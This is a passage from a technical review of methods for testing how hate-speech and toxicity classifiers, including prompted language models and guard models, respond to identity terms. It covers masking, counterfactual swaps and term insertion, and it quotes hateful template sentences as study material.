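The Founta2018 hate classifier has similar necessity for women (0.82) and Muslims (0.89), so a tester who only masked the terms would see little difference between the groups. But the classifier wrongly flagged one of the 45 harmless sentences about women and 35 of those about Muslims. Sufficiency reflects this difference, at 0.29 for women and 0.81 for Muslims. Across the 12 combinations of classifier and group, the rate of wrong flags correlates more strongly with sufficiency (0.95) than with necessity (0.49).

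The close match rests on only twelve points from two groups, and it partly follows from how sufficiency is measured. Keeping "Muslims" and replacing the rest of a sentence with neutral text produces a sentence much like a harmless one about Muslims, so sufficiency is nearly a direct estimate of the error it predicts. The match is therefore a less impressive finding, but sufficiency is still useful because a tester can estimate the error from hateful sentences alone.

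In "These women disgust me so much", the word "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 for the Founta2018 hate classifier's prediction. When the sentence was about Muslims instead, the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.20 and the sufficiency of "Muslims" was 1, so the prediction depended little on the feeling expressed towards them.

Low necessity is associated with a different error, flagging hostility towards targets that are not protected groups. The Founta2018 abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups, and it flagged 37% of sentences about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen2021 hate classifier had the highest necessity and flagged none of them. Low necessity is not always a fault, because abuse does not have to target a protected group. An abuse classifier should therefore depend less on the group's name than a hate speech classifier, and it did in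 five of the six comparisons.

Using mask symbols instead of generated text lowered necessity but changed the sufficiency figures by at most 0.01. This close agreement is surprising, and it would be wise to repeat the comparison before relying on it.

### Why one importance score is not enough

Most explanation methods give each word a single score. SHAP, one of the most popular, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are words. Let v be the classifier's average output when only certain words are kept. If only "hate" and "women" can influence the output, the Shapley value of "women" is

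½ [v(women) − v(no words)] + ½ [v(hate, women) − v(hate)]

The left bracket measures the term's effect in an otherwise neutral text, which is close to its sufficiency. The right bracket is the mask effect. The brackets are 0 and 1 for the imaginary classifier that flags only texts with both words, and 1 and 0 for the one that flags texts with either word. Both classifiers give the term a Shapley value of 0.5, although the first is close to ideal and the second flags harmless texts such as "Women vote".

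Watson and colleagues proved more generally that a word's Shapley value is its average contribution to the sufficiency of random sets of the other words. In a 20-word comment, the plain mask effect has a weight of only one twentieth in that average.

The real classifiers, too, could have similar SHAP scores but very different error rates. For "Muslims", the average SHAP score was 0.39 in the Founta2018 abuse classifier and 0.37 in the Davidson2017 abuse classifier, but the first wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the second 22%. Their sufficiency scores were 0.82 and 0.41. LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" an average score of −0.002 in the Davidson2017 hate classifier, which also wrongly flagged 78%. Over all 12 combinations, the correlation with wrong flags is 0.76 for SHAP and 0.62 for LIME, so both are informative, but less so than sufficiency.

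SHAP is easier to interpret when the text is known to be harmless, because little else could then justify a flag. Hartmann and colleagues applied it this way to the false positives of five commercial services, with a mask symbol as the replacement. Two of the researchers read a sample and looked for neutral sentences in which only the group's name had raised the score. These made up 15% to 27% of the false positives for four of the services, and 6% for Perspective.

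### When two cues each suffice

If either of two cues is enough for a flag, as with "Christian" and "Church", masking one at a time shows little or no effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a tiny network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a test that changes one input at a time would rate both as unimportant. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) creates pairs of such features to test whether explanation methods give both equal credit. Masking one feature at a time passes this test, but the result is useless because both get zero credit.

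In abusive comments, the cues are often the group's name and an insult. Hartmann and colleagues found that replacing a minority group's name with a dominant group's usually changed scores less in hateful texts than in harmless ones. Of the five services, Amazon Comprehend had the strongest bias, which was against Muslim and Jewish terms. This bias disappeared in hateful texts, so a test that used only those texts would have missed it.

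The solution is to mask the cues separately and together. Suppose a comment that calls Muslims idiots gets these scores:

| Words left visible | Score |
| --- | --- |
| "Muslims" and "idiots" | 0.95 |
| "idiots" only | 0.93 |
| "Muslims" only | 0.85 |
| neither | 0.10 |

Masking "Muslims" lowers the score by only 0.02 when the insult is visible, but by 0.75 when the insult is also masked. The interaction between the two words is the difference between these effects, 0.02 − 0.75 = −0.73. A negative interaction means that the words can substitute for each other, while a positive one means that they raise the score by more together than the sum of their separate effects, as "hate" and "women" should.

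With more than two cues, the tester has to search for the set of words that matters. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proposes choosing a small set S that minimises

α × |full score − score with only S visible| + (1 − α) × |score with S masked − score with everything masked|

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much sufficiency counts relative to necessity. In the example, "Muslims" alone is nearly sufficient, with a gap of 0.10, but far from necessary, with a gap of 0.83. The pair has gaps of zero on both counts, so the search would choose the pair. The paper tested this on tables and images rather than text, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with the length of a comment.

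A combination of words can also be sufficient when it should not be. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, studied sentences that combine a protected group with a word for disgust or a similar emotion. They took 140 hateful HateCheck sentences like "[group] are disgusting" and 140 that object to such remarks, like "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". They then averaged each classifier's error rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The average was 0.41 for a classifier trained on Civil Comments, 0.40 for one trained on other data from Jigsaw, and 0.50 for one trained on tweets. Because there were equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, a classifier that gave them all the same score would also get 0.50, so the tweet classifier did no better than chance at telling them apart. Masking the group's name would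 not have revealed this.

### Inserting terms into harmless texts

A tester can also check sufficiency by adding a term to texts that lack it. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, did this and also masked the same terms in toxic texts. They used a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and compared three lists of terms. The first had 13 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues, and the second had the ten words most strongly associated with the toxic label in the training data. For the third, they calculated each word's salience, or how strongly the classifier's output responded to it, in every toxic training comment and kept the ten words with the highest average, all of which were swear words or insults.

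They inserted each term at a random position in 10,000 non-toxic comments and masked the terms wherever they occurred in 8,858 toxic ones. The table shows the average change in the toxicity score, with the standard deviation across terms in brackets.

| List | Inserted into non-toxic comments | Masked in toxic comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity terms | +0.06 (0.08) | −0.12 (0.15) |
| Words associated with the toxic label | +0.31 (0.19) | −0.22 (0.10) |
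| Words with the highest salience | +0.41 (0.08) | −0.34 (0.08) |

Ebert and colleagues concluded that the classifier did not seem sensitive to the identity terms. This is fair for the list as a whole, since inserting an insult or swear word from the salience list had about seven times the effect. But the standard deviation for the identity terms is larger than the mean, and with 13 terms, these figures are consistent with one of them raising scores by about 0.3. The list includes "heterosexual" and "atheist", which Dixon and colleagues found slightly less often in toxic comments than in comments overall, and such terms would lower the average. The same classifier gave 0.85 to "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people", a comment labelled non-toxic.

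The choice of texts probably also made the effects smaller. Most non-toxic comments have low scores, and Ghosh and colleagues found that group names change scores most in moderately hostile sentences. In the toxic comments, any insults remained when the identity term was masked and could have kept the score high. The masking result may also be based on few examples, since the paper reports only 55 occurrences of the identity terms in toxic comments. That seems too low for a total. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia data, "gay" alone was in 3% of toxic comments, which would be about 270 comments here, so 55 may be an average per term.

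Random insertion also produces sentences like "Thanks for gay fixing the link", in which the term refers to nobody. Ebert and colleagues reply that many Wikipedia comments are ungrammatical. A more natural test would insert the term where it describes somebody, turning "my neighbours" into "my Muslim neighbours". Any rise in the score would then come from naming the group in a harmless text.

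## When an identity term may rightly change the prediction

In an attack such as "I hate women", the group's name is part of what makes the text hate speech, so hiding it can change the correct label. The tester therefore needs to know the correct label for the masked text before counting a mask effect as a fault.

### What label does a masked text deserve?

Perspective's definition of toxicity doesn't mention groups, so an insult usually stays toxic without the target's name. Hate speech, however, usually requires a protected target. Ramponi and Tonelli use a list of protected characteristics that reflects American, European and British equality law. When they prepared the posts from Gab, they classed attacks on political groups as non-hateful. By this standard, "Muslims should be locked up" is hate speech and "Democrats should be locked up" is not, although they are equally hostile.

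If "people" replaces the identity term, the score should fall, because "People should be locked up" is not hateful. But "□ should be locked up" could be hateful or not, depending on the missing word, so it has no correct label. If the score falls with the mask symbol, the tester learns how the classifier handles missing information, but not whether it made a mistake.

Changing the identity terms in a harmless text rarely changes its correct label. Three of the researchers in the study by Fryer and colleagues judged whether altered versions of 200 comments about Islam deserved the same label as the originals. They judged that the label still applied to 99.5% of the versions with the keywords deleted, 100% of those with Christian terms substituted, and 96.3% of those rewritten by a language model. But all the originals were comments that few readers had found toxic, so these figures don't apply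 to abusive comments.

Perspective's score predicts how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, so readers' ratings can help determine how large a mask effect *should* be. If 70% of one group of readers find a comment toxic and 40% of a second group find its masked version toxic, the correct mask effect is 0.30. A classifier with a mask effect of 0.45 then overreacts by 0.15. This method is expensive, and it makes readers' prejudices part of the standard, because readers who are prejudiced against a group will rate comments about it accordingly.

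### Asymmetric counterfactuals

Garg and colleagues call a pair of texts an "asymmetric counterfactual" if the texts differ only in the identity term but deserve different labels. Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because internet users often use "gay" as an insult, but not "straight". Other pairs are asymmetric because a stereotype applies to only one group, or because one group is more vulnerable. Forcing equal scores on such a pair can harm the vulnerable group, since the classifier may let the insult through.

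In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) discuss a hateful sentence that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. It stays hateful if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but they argue that with "women" it is no longer hate speech. So whether a sentence is suitable for a swap depends on the replacement term.

Garg and colleagues suggest concentrating on comments that people have labelled non-toxic. Swapping the identity term in these comments is less likely to change the correct label. Suppose a comment is toxic if it names one group, because of a stereotype, and harmless if it names any of 34 others. If the original comment names the stereotyped group, all 34 possible swaps change the correct label from toxic to non-toxic. If it names another group, only one of the 34 swaps changes the correct label. Comments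 that use a stereotype are also more likely to name the stereotyped group, so most of them are toxic.

The restriction works even better for masking than for swapping, because masking an identity term can't introduce the stereotyped group into the text. Garg and colleagues mention "black power" as an exception to their rule. Swapping "black" for "white" turns a slogan of Black pride into a white supremacist one, but masking leaves only "□ power".

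Masking an identity term may rightly raise a comment's toxicity score. Suppose a woman writes that she is a lesbian and then cheerfully uses a slur that lesbians have reclaimed. If the tester masks "lesbian" but not the slur, readers lose their main reason to take the comment as friendly.

The rule also requires someone to label the comments first, and it does not test whether the classifier misses abuse. Garg and colleagues expect it to work less well for tasks such as sentiment classification, where asymmetric pairs may not fall mostly under one label.

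### Can a language model sort the pairs?

*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020), an earlier version of the work by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, proposed excluding asymmetric pairs automatically. The method relies on the language model GPT-2, which estimates how likely each word is after the words before it. The log-likelihood of a whole sentence is

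log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The method uses GPT-2 to calculate the likelihood of the original sentence and of versions that replace its identity term with others from a list of 77. It keeps only the versions that are at least as likely as the original. A sentence about terrorism that mentions "Muslim" or "Arab", for example, should be more likely than most of its versions, so the method keeps few of them. The method deliberately uses GPT-2's stereotypes to recognise sentences that depend on a stereotype.

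To check the sorting, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave annotators from their own team 250 posts, each with two possible substitutes for the group's name. The annotators chose the substitute that better preserved the hate speech and the likelihood of the sentence. They agreed with the program 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the sorting is crude.

Likelihood is also a poor substitute for the correct label. "Muslims fast during Ramadan" is probably more likely than the same sentence about any other group, so the program would discard every swap. But a classifier that flags this harmless sentence is clearly wrong. The filter would therefore remove some of the most useful test sentences.

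### Classifiers that never see the terms

If identity terms matter for some labels, a classifier that cannot use them should lose accuracy. Garg and colleagues tested this with 160,000 comments from Wikipedia. They used 35 identity terms in training and held back 12 others, to see whether any improvement would extend to terms that the developer had not listed. They compared three methods:

- Blindness replaces every listed term with the word IDENTITY, so the classifier knows that a group is mentioned but not which one.
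- Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with different identity terms and the same labels.
- Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the classifier during training if a comment and a swapped version of it get different log-odds.

With g as the log-odds and x′ as a randomly chosen swapped version of comment x, the training loss in logit pairing is

loss = classification error + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

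where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the gap, the average change in score when one term replaces another, on comments from a different forum.

| Method | Non-toxic comments, listed terms | Non-toxic comments, unlisted terms | Toxic comments, listed terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
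| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

Blindness reduces the gap to zero by construction, because swapping one listed term for another gives the classifier the same input. It made almost no difference for unlisted terms. Logit pairing reduced the gap for unlisted terms slightly more, but most of it remained.

A classifier with a gap of zero can still treat every group badly. After blindness, "Some people are gay", "Some people are Jewish" and "Some people are straight" all scored 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged all three harmless sentences, while the ordinary classifier had flagged only the first. The placeholder IDENTITY scored 0.54 on its own, probably because it stood for all 35 terms, including those that are common in toxic comments.

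Logit pairing also gave the three sentences nearly equal scores, but these were 0.13 or 0.14. A swap test can't distinguish this classifier from the blind one. A masking test could, if it replaced "gay" with an ordinary word such as "tall".

Accuracy over all comments hardly changed with any of the methods. But in comments that contained identity terms, the methods that reduced the gap made the classifier better at recognising harmless comments and worse at recognising toxic ones. With the strongest logit pairing, the share of harmless comments recognised differed between two groups' terms by an average of 4.1 percentage points, down from 8.4. For toxic comments, the average difference rose from 8.2 to 11.2 points, so treating the terms alike made the classifier's protection against abuse less equal.

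### The comments that the classifier newly missed

Garg and colleagues compared the strongest logit-pairing classifier with the ordinary one on toxic comments. The logit-pairing classifier missed 83 comments that the ordinary one caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, and none of the 20, had asymmetric counterfactuals.

In about a third of the new misses, the comment's toxicity depended on the identity term. Garg and colleagues call this a large chunk of the loss, but the other 56 comments should be toxic whichever group they name, so those misses need another explanation. Perhaps the identity term had been pushing borderline comments over the threshold. If the insults in a comment give it log-odds of −0.3 and the group's name adds 0.6, its score is 0.57. Without the name, its score is 0.43 and the classifier misses it. If so,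 the ordinary classifier caught these comments partly because they named a group, which is a bad reason to call them toxic.

Garg and colleagues tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, so that training wouldn't force equal scores on asymmetric pairs. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029. The network had learned to represent all the identity terms in nearly the same way, and it used these representations for toxic comments too.

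Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had more success when they applied the penalty only to the pairs that GPT-2 had sorted as interchangeable. They measured F1, which combines the share of hateful posts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On Gab, F1 was 73.3, the same as without the penalty, while applying the penalty only to non-hateful posts lowered F1 to 70.0. Even a crude sorting of the pairs can apparently help in training.

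### Teaching a classifier that the term matters

Another kind of training data has the opposite effect on classifiers. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) used texts that crowdworkers or experts had minimally edited to reverse the correct label. Many of these edits changed a gendered word or the name of a group. Each such edit is direct evidence that the editor thought the term decided the label.

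For each task, the researchers trained one BERT classifier on only original texts and another on a mix of original and edited texts, then tested both on tweets that contained identity terms.

| Task and training data | Harmless tweets wrongly flagged | Hateful or sexist tweets missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, originals only | 36% | 44% |
| Hate speech, with edited texts | 43% | 24% |
| Sexism, originals only | 16% | 64% |
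| Sexism, with edited texts | 37% | 33% |

The classifiers caught far more abuse but also flagged more harmless tweets. Blindness and logit pairing had the opposite effect. In both cases, the classifier made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, so a small mask effect in abusive texts is not necessarily better than a large one.

Training the hate speech classifier on the edited texts can reduce both kinds of error. On HateCheck's short test sentences, it missed 13% of hateful sentences instead of 35% and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless ones instead of 24%. It no longer flagged "I absolutely adore Muslims", for example. Sen and colleagues recommend combining edits of identity words with other edits, such as added negations, because classifiers trained only on edits of identity words tended to flag harmless texts most often.

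### Retraining and masking answer different questions

Some researchers hide identity terms in the training data, train a new classifier and see whether it is less accurate. This measures how much useful information the terms carry that the other words don't, whereas masking the terms at test time measures how much a particular trained classifier uses them.

A masking test can show a large effect for a term even when removing the term and retraining does not reduce accuracy. Suppose every comment that contains "Muslim" also contains "mosque". A classifier starts from even odds and adds 2 to the log-odds for "Muslim" and nothing for "mosque", so it scores these comments at 0.88. Masking "Muslim" lowers the score to 0.50, an effect of 0.38. The developer then removes "Muslim" from the data and retrains. The new classifier adds 2 for "mosque" instead and is just as accurate. The comments still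 score 0.88, so the people who wrote them are no better off.

Accuracy can also stay the same because a term misleads the classifier as often as it helps. If "gay" leads it to catch 20 more abusive comments and flag 20 more harmless ones, retraining without the word doesn't change the number of errors.

This affects how to interpret an experiment by Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*. Their dataset has 6,000 Reddit comments with human scores from −1 (very supportive) to 1 (very offensive). For an "identity-agnostic" version, they replaced listed identity terms with "[group]". They then trained and tested three kinds of model on each version. For the best model, HateBERT, the correlation between predictions and human scores was 0.886 with the terms and 0.883 without them. For the other two models, the correlation fell by 0.004 and 0.007 when the terms were replaced.

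Hada and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to benefit from the association between identity terms and offensiveness, at least for the terms on the list. The result supports the view that the terms add little to accuracy. It doesn't show that a model trained on the original comments ignores the terms, because the researchers never had that model score the same comment with and without the term.

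An average over all comments can also hide a sizeable effect on some of them. HateBERT's mean squared error was 0.025. If identity terms shifted its predictions by 0.1 in a tenth of the comments, and these shifts were unrelated to its other errors, they would add 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 to the mean squared error. That is no more than the ±0.001 margin Hada and colleagues give for that error.

The masked comments also kept the scores that people had given the originals. One original, "You look like a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection", scored 0.438. Nobody rated it with "[group]" in place of "lesbian", so it is unclear whether 0.438 is still the right score for the masked version.

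Masking the terms hurt performance more in hate speech data than in *Ruddit*. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with the group terms masked, F1 fell from 73.3 to 71.2 on Gab and from 78.5 to 70.9 on Stormfront. The difference makes sense because hate speech, unlike offensive comments in general, usually needs a protected target.

Part of the loss may have another cause, however. If the researchers had also masked the test sentences, swapping one group for another would have changed nothing, and the gaps would have been zero, as they were with blindness. The reported gaps are well above zero, which suggests that the classifier was trained without the terms and tested with them. That would make the *unmasked* texts the unfamiliar input. But three of the four gaps match the ordinary classifier's to two decimal places, so there may also be a copying error.

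### What NLPGuard removes

Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *NLPGuard*, retrained a classifier and then checked which words the new one relied on. Their standard is "fairness through unawareness", which requires that a classifier not explicitly use protected characteristics. Their main experiment used a BERT toxicity classifier and worked as follows:

1. An explanation method estimated how much each word contributed to the classifier's toxic predictions, and the researchers kept the 400 words with the highest average.
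2. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then a current language model, marked the words that referred to a protected characteristic. It marked 93 of the 400, while two human experts marked 72 and 66.
3. The researchers removed these words, or all texts containing them, from the training data and trained a new classifier.
4. They repeated the first two steps on the new classifier.

The count fell from 93 to 40 when they removed the words and to 37 when they removed whole texts. F1, here averaged over toxic and non-toxic comments, rose slightly from 0.815 to 0.828 with the words removed and to 0.816 with whole texts removed. The new classifiers flagged fewer harmless comments, as in the experiments by Garg and colleagues, but F1 alone doesn't show whether they also missed more toxic ones.

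Removing the words from the training data did not stop the new classifier from responding to them. Of its 40 protected words, 21 had been among the original 93. BERT had probably learned associations with these 21 words before it was trained on any labelled comments. The other 19 were new. The share of new words was higher in a sentiment classifier. Of its 200 most negative words, 16 referred to protected characteristics both before and after the treatment, but 14 of the later 16 were new.

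Counting the words in the top 400 is also a rough measure of influence, because a word can drop from rank 400 to 401 and leave the count while its effect on scores hardly changes. Masking the identity terms in the same comments and testing the classifier before and after retraining would directly measure how much each version's scores depend on those terms.

Unawareness suits some tasks better than others, so Greco and colleagues let developers choose which characteristics to remove. A hate speech classifier may need to keep nearly all of them, because under most definitions, recognising hate speech requires recognising that the target is protected.

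### Hiding the group from the people who label

One kind of bias classifier needs masked texts to work as intended. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had language models complete openings such as "The woman worked as" to test whether the models write more negatively about some groups than others. They built a classifier to grade the results for "regard", meaning how positively or negatively a text makes people see a group.

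The researchers replaced the group's name with XYZ before people labelled the generated sentences, so "The woman had a job" became "XYZ had a job". The annotators could then judge what a sentence said about somebody without being influenced by who it was. Dropping unclear cases left 302 labelled sentences. The best classifier, based on BERT, correctly classified about 79% of 30 test sentences, a set so small that each sentence changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

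The classifier then scored 500 new texts for each group in each of two contexts. Sheng and colleagues say they replaced the group's name with XYZ in the sentences that people labelled, but not whether they did the same in these new texts. If they did, any differences in scores between groups would have to come from the rest of the text. If they left in phrases like "The gay person", some of the difference might come from the effect of the word "gay" on the classifier. The classifier would also be scoring unfamiliar input, because its labelled examples contained XYZ.

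Hiding the name is sensible for this purpose, but it gives asymmetric counterfactuals the same label. The instructions to annotators give "XYZ had a stocky build and wore a dark hoodie" as an example of a neutral sentence. If "The Black man" replaced XYZ, many readers would recognise a stereotype about crime. A regard classifier can't make that distinction if the group is masked in its input.

### Words that still reveal the group

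Some sentences still reveal the person's gender after XYZ replaces the name. Sheng and colleagues' examples include "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" and a sentence in which XYZ works as a waitress. The words "her" and "waitress" could affect a classifier's prediction much as "woman" would.

In other texts, readers can infer the group from the topic. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues selected 500 Gab posts in which GPT-2 found the original group's name more likely than any substitute. They hid the name and asked three annotators to pick it from four choices. The annotators were right 75% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. These posts were unusually revealing, since the original name ranked first in only 2.9% of the whole collection, but they are also the posts in which the choice of group matters most.

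One of their examples of a stereotypical post accuses women of lying about rape. With "women" hidden, most readers would still know whom it attacks, so a hate speech classifier should still flag it. A mask effect near zero would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier inferred the target from the accusation or flags anything that mentions rape. The tester could add a harmless sentence on the same subject, such as "The trial for rape begins on Monday", and see whether the classifier flags that too.

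## What the tests have found in classifiers

Few published results come from masking tests in the strict sense. Most researchers have swapped one group's term for another's or inserted terms into templates, so their figures are mostly comparisons between groups.

### Language models prompted to find hate speech

The most recent results come from a swap test by Wang and Song, who used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. In September 2026 they asked four language models to label each sentence and give a short reason. All four did well on the usual measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences labeled correctly. They scored between 0.953 and 0.966 on HateCheck's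 full 3,728 sentences.

To isolate the effect of the group's name, they calculated an excess error for each group. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the model mislabels template t when it names group g, and 0 if the label is right. Then

excess error of g = average over templates t of [ e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the six other groups h ]

A model makes an error when it fails to flag a hateful template or flags a harmless one. If it misses only the version of a hateful template about women, the excess error for that template is 1 for women and −1/6 for each of the other six groups. The seven excess errors always add up to zero, so a model that missed half the abuse of every group would score zero for each and look even-handed.

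| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates whose label depends on the group | Excess misses, women (points) | Excess misses, immigrants (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | +8.3 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | +4.4 | +0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The confidence interval for women excludes zero in the first three models, while the interval for immigrants excludes zero only in Hy4 Preview. Overall accuracy does not predict these results. DeepSeek Flash was the most accurate model but the second least consistent, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash was the least accurate but the most consistent.

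Hy4 Preview's inconsistency almost entirely involves two groups, women and immigrants. Its label depended on the group in 34 templates, and in 30 of these it missed the version about women. It also missed 15 versions about immigrants. The published rates imply three or four misses for the other five groups together. The misses don't look random, because when the model missed a sentence, it tended to miss misspelled variants of it too.

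### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song compared each model's explanation for every missed sentence about women with its explanations for the same sentence about other groups. They used a program to search the explanations for phrases that denied an attack on a group or treated the remark as personal. Such phrases appeared in 73% of Hy4 Preview's explanations for its misses, but in 4% of its explanations for the matching sentences it got right. For DeepSeek Flash, the figures were 56% and 7%. When Hy4 Preview missed hostility to immigrants, it often described the sentence as political commentary instead.

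The reasons are weaker evidence than the labels. Any model that labels a sentence harmless has to give a reason that fits that label, so some difference between the two sets of reasons was inevitable. The prompt also listed the label before the reason, so the models may have produced the reason only to fit the label. Still, many other reasons could have justified the labels, so the frequency of this one is informative.

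Some of the sentences are also less alike than their shared template suggests. All four models received "I really am just going to murder that woman", and GLM-5.3-Flash's response described it as hyperbole aimed at an individual. "Woman" is the ordinary word for an adult female, but "that trans person" mentions a trait that the speaker had no need to specify. A reader could reasonably see more group hatred in the threat against "that trans person", which would make the pair an asymmetric counterfactual, although HateCheck labels both sentences hateful. This explanation doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 Preview also missed.

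### Adding a definition

The models may have lacked a clear definition of which groups count as protected. To check this, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt and repeated the test.

With the definition, Hy4 Preview's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, and DeepSeek Flash's fell from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the definition leaves the gap intact. That conclusion is too strong for DeepSeek Flash, whose gap shrank by about 40%. The confidence interval for the change runs from a 4.1-point reduction, which would nearly close the gap, to a 0.5-point increase. The definition may have helped, but it clearly did not eliminate the gap.

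For immigrants, adding the definition to the prompt raised Hy4 Preview's excess misses from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition mentions national or ethnic origin but not immigration status. The model missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that the definition does not list immigrants. Anyone who uses a legal or company definition in a moderation prompt should therefore test the groups that the definition leaves out.

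### Wrong flags and reclaimed slurs

For harmless sentences, by contrast, most of the gaps between groups shrank or vanished when Wang and Song compared only identical templates, as with GLM-5.3-Flash and Black people. The gaps came largely from HateCheck's other 132 templates, which do not exist for all seven groups. Of these, 81 test reclaimed slurs and 30 test harmless words that look like slurs.

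The controlled comparison uses only 96 harmless templates, so a single error moves a group's rate by about one point, and a small overreaction could easily go unnoticed. The flags on reclaimed slurs are real errors too, and they affect members of the group who use the word among themselves. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation misses how much attitudes to such words vary within a community.

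All four models mislabelled the same 26 sentences, compared with about three expected by chance. In 24 of these, the models flagged abuse of an individual or an unprotected target, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck does not count as hate speech. Models that flag such abuse will often still flag an abusive sentence after "people" replaces the group's name, so their mask effects on abusive texts may be small.

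### Older classifiers and a guard model

Wang and Song note that a 2021 study had already found the gap for women in BERT classifiers, which missed abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups.

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, ran a similar swap test on scores instead of labels. They filled each of 333 HateCheck templates with the same seven group names and subtracted the median of the seven scores from each score. For each group, the average difference across templates shows whether its name tends to push the score above or below the median. They tested two research classifiers (HateBERT and ToxDect-roberta), Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that developers use to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

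All five classifiers gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. ToxDect-roberta had the largest bias, +33.9% for Black people, although its developers had trained it specifically to reduce bias. The larger Llama Guard model was less biased than the smaller one.

Jin and colleagues then measured how much hate speech the classifiers caught in a second collection of more natural sentences written by GPT-3.5. The table gives the share they caught for five of the groups.

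| Classifier | Women | Disabled people | Immigrants | Muslims | Black people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxDect-roberta | 25% | 23% | 36% | 97% | 96% |
| Perspective | 62% | 55% | 58% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 3 (larger) | 83% | 93% | 79% | 99% | 98% |

The sentences differ between groups, so some of these gaps may come from harder sentences rather than the names. But a simple correction suggests that the names matter. When the researchers subtracted each group's measured bias from Perspective's scores, the share of hate speech caught rose from 62% to 78% for women and from 55% to 75% for disabled people, with few extra false positives. For gay people, whose name had been raising the scores, the share fell from 95% to 86%, but the flags became more accurate. The same correction did almost nothing for Llama Guard, because nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1 and a small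 subtraction rarely moves them across the threshold.

Llama Guard 3 is two years old, and there is little evidence on newer guard models. Llama Guard 3 performed worst on immigrants and women, the same two groups that Hy4 Preview missed most often, so either result is less likely to be specific to one model.

### When the group's name outweighs the sentiment

Classifiers also mistake other negative feelings for hate. In the test by Jin and colleagues, HateBERT correctly classified 91% of the harmless sentences that expressed a positive emotion, but only 32% of those that expressed a negative one, such as sadness or disapproval of hate speech. This raises the question of whether the feeling a sentence expresses or the group it names has more influence on the classification.

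*Towards Procedural Fairness* addressed this with a publicly available toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa, whose developer had already trained it to reduce bias. The researchers inserted terms into sentences, but they measured the effect inside the network:

1. They wrote sentences like "They are terrible" with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.
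2. For each level, they averaged the network's internal values over 50 of these sentences. The average is a direction inside the network that stands for that sentiment.
3. They took 1,000 random tweets and calculated whether a tiny step in that direction would raise each tweet's toxicity score.

Sensitivity is the share of tweets whose score would rise. With "they" as the subject, it was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and zero for the rest, which is roughly what one would want. The pattern was similar with "these people".

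When the sentences named a group, the classifier's toxicity and insult scores no longer followed the sentiment as they should, except for women. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, sensitivity stayed high even for very positive adjectives, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a text would tend to raise its toxicity score. For disabled people, the classifier did not respond even to very negative adjectives.

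The method counts how often the score would rise, not by how much, so a sensitivity near 1 could reflect many tiny increases. It also covers only one classifier and one sentence pattern. A masking test could measure the size of the increases, since "These people are wonderful" is "Black people are wonderful" with the identity term replaced by a neutral word.

### A Dutch classifier before and after retraining

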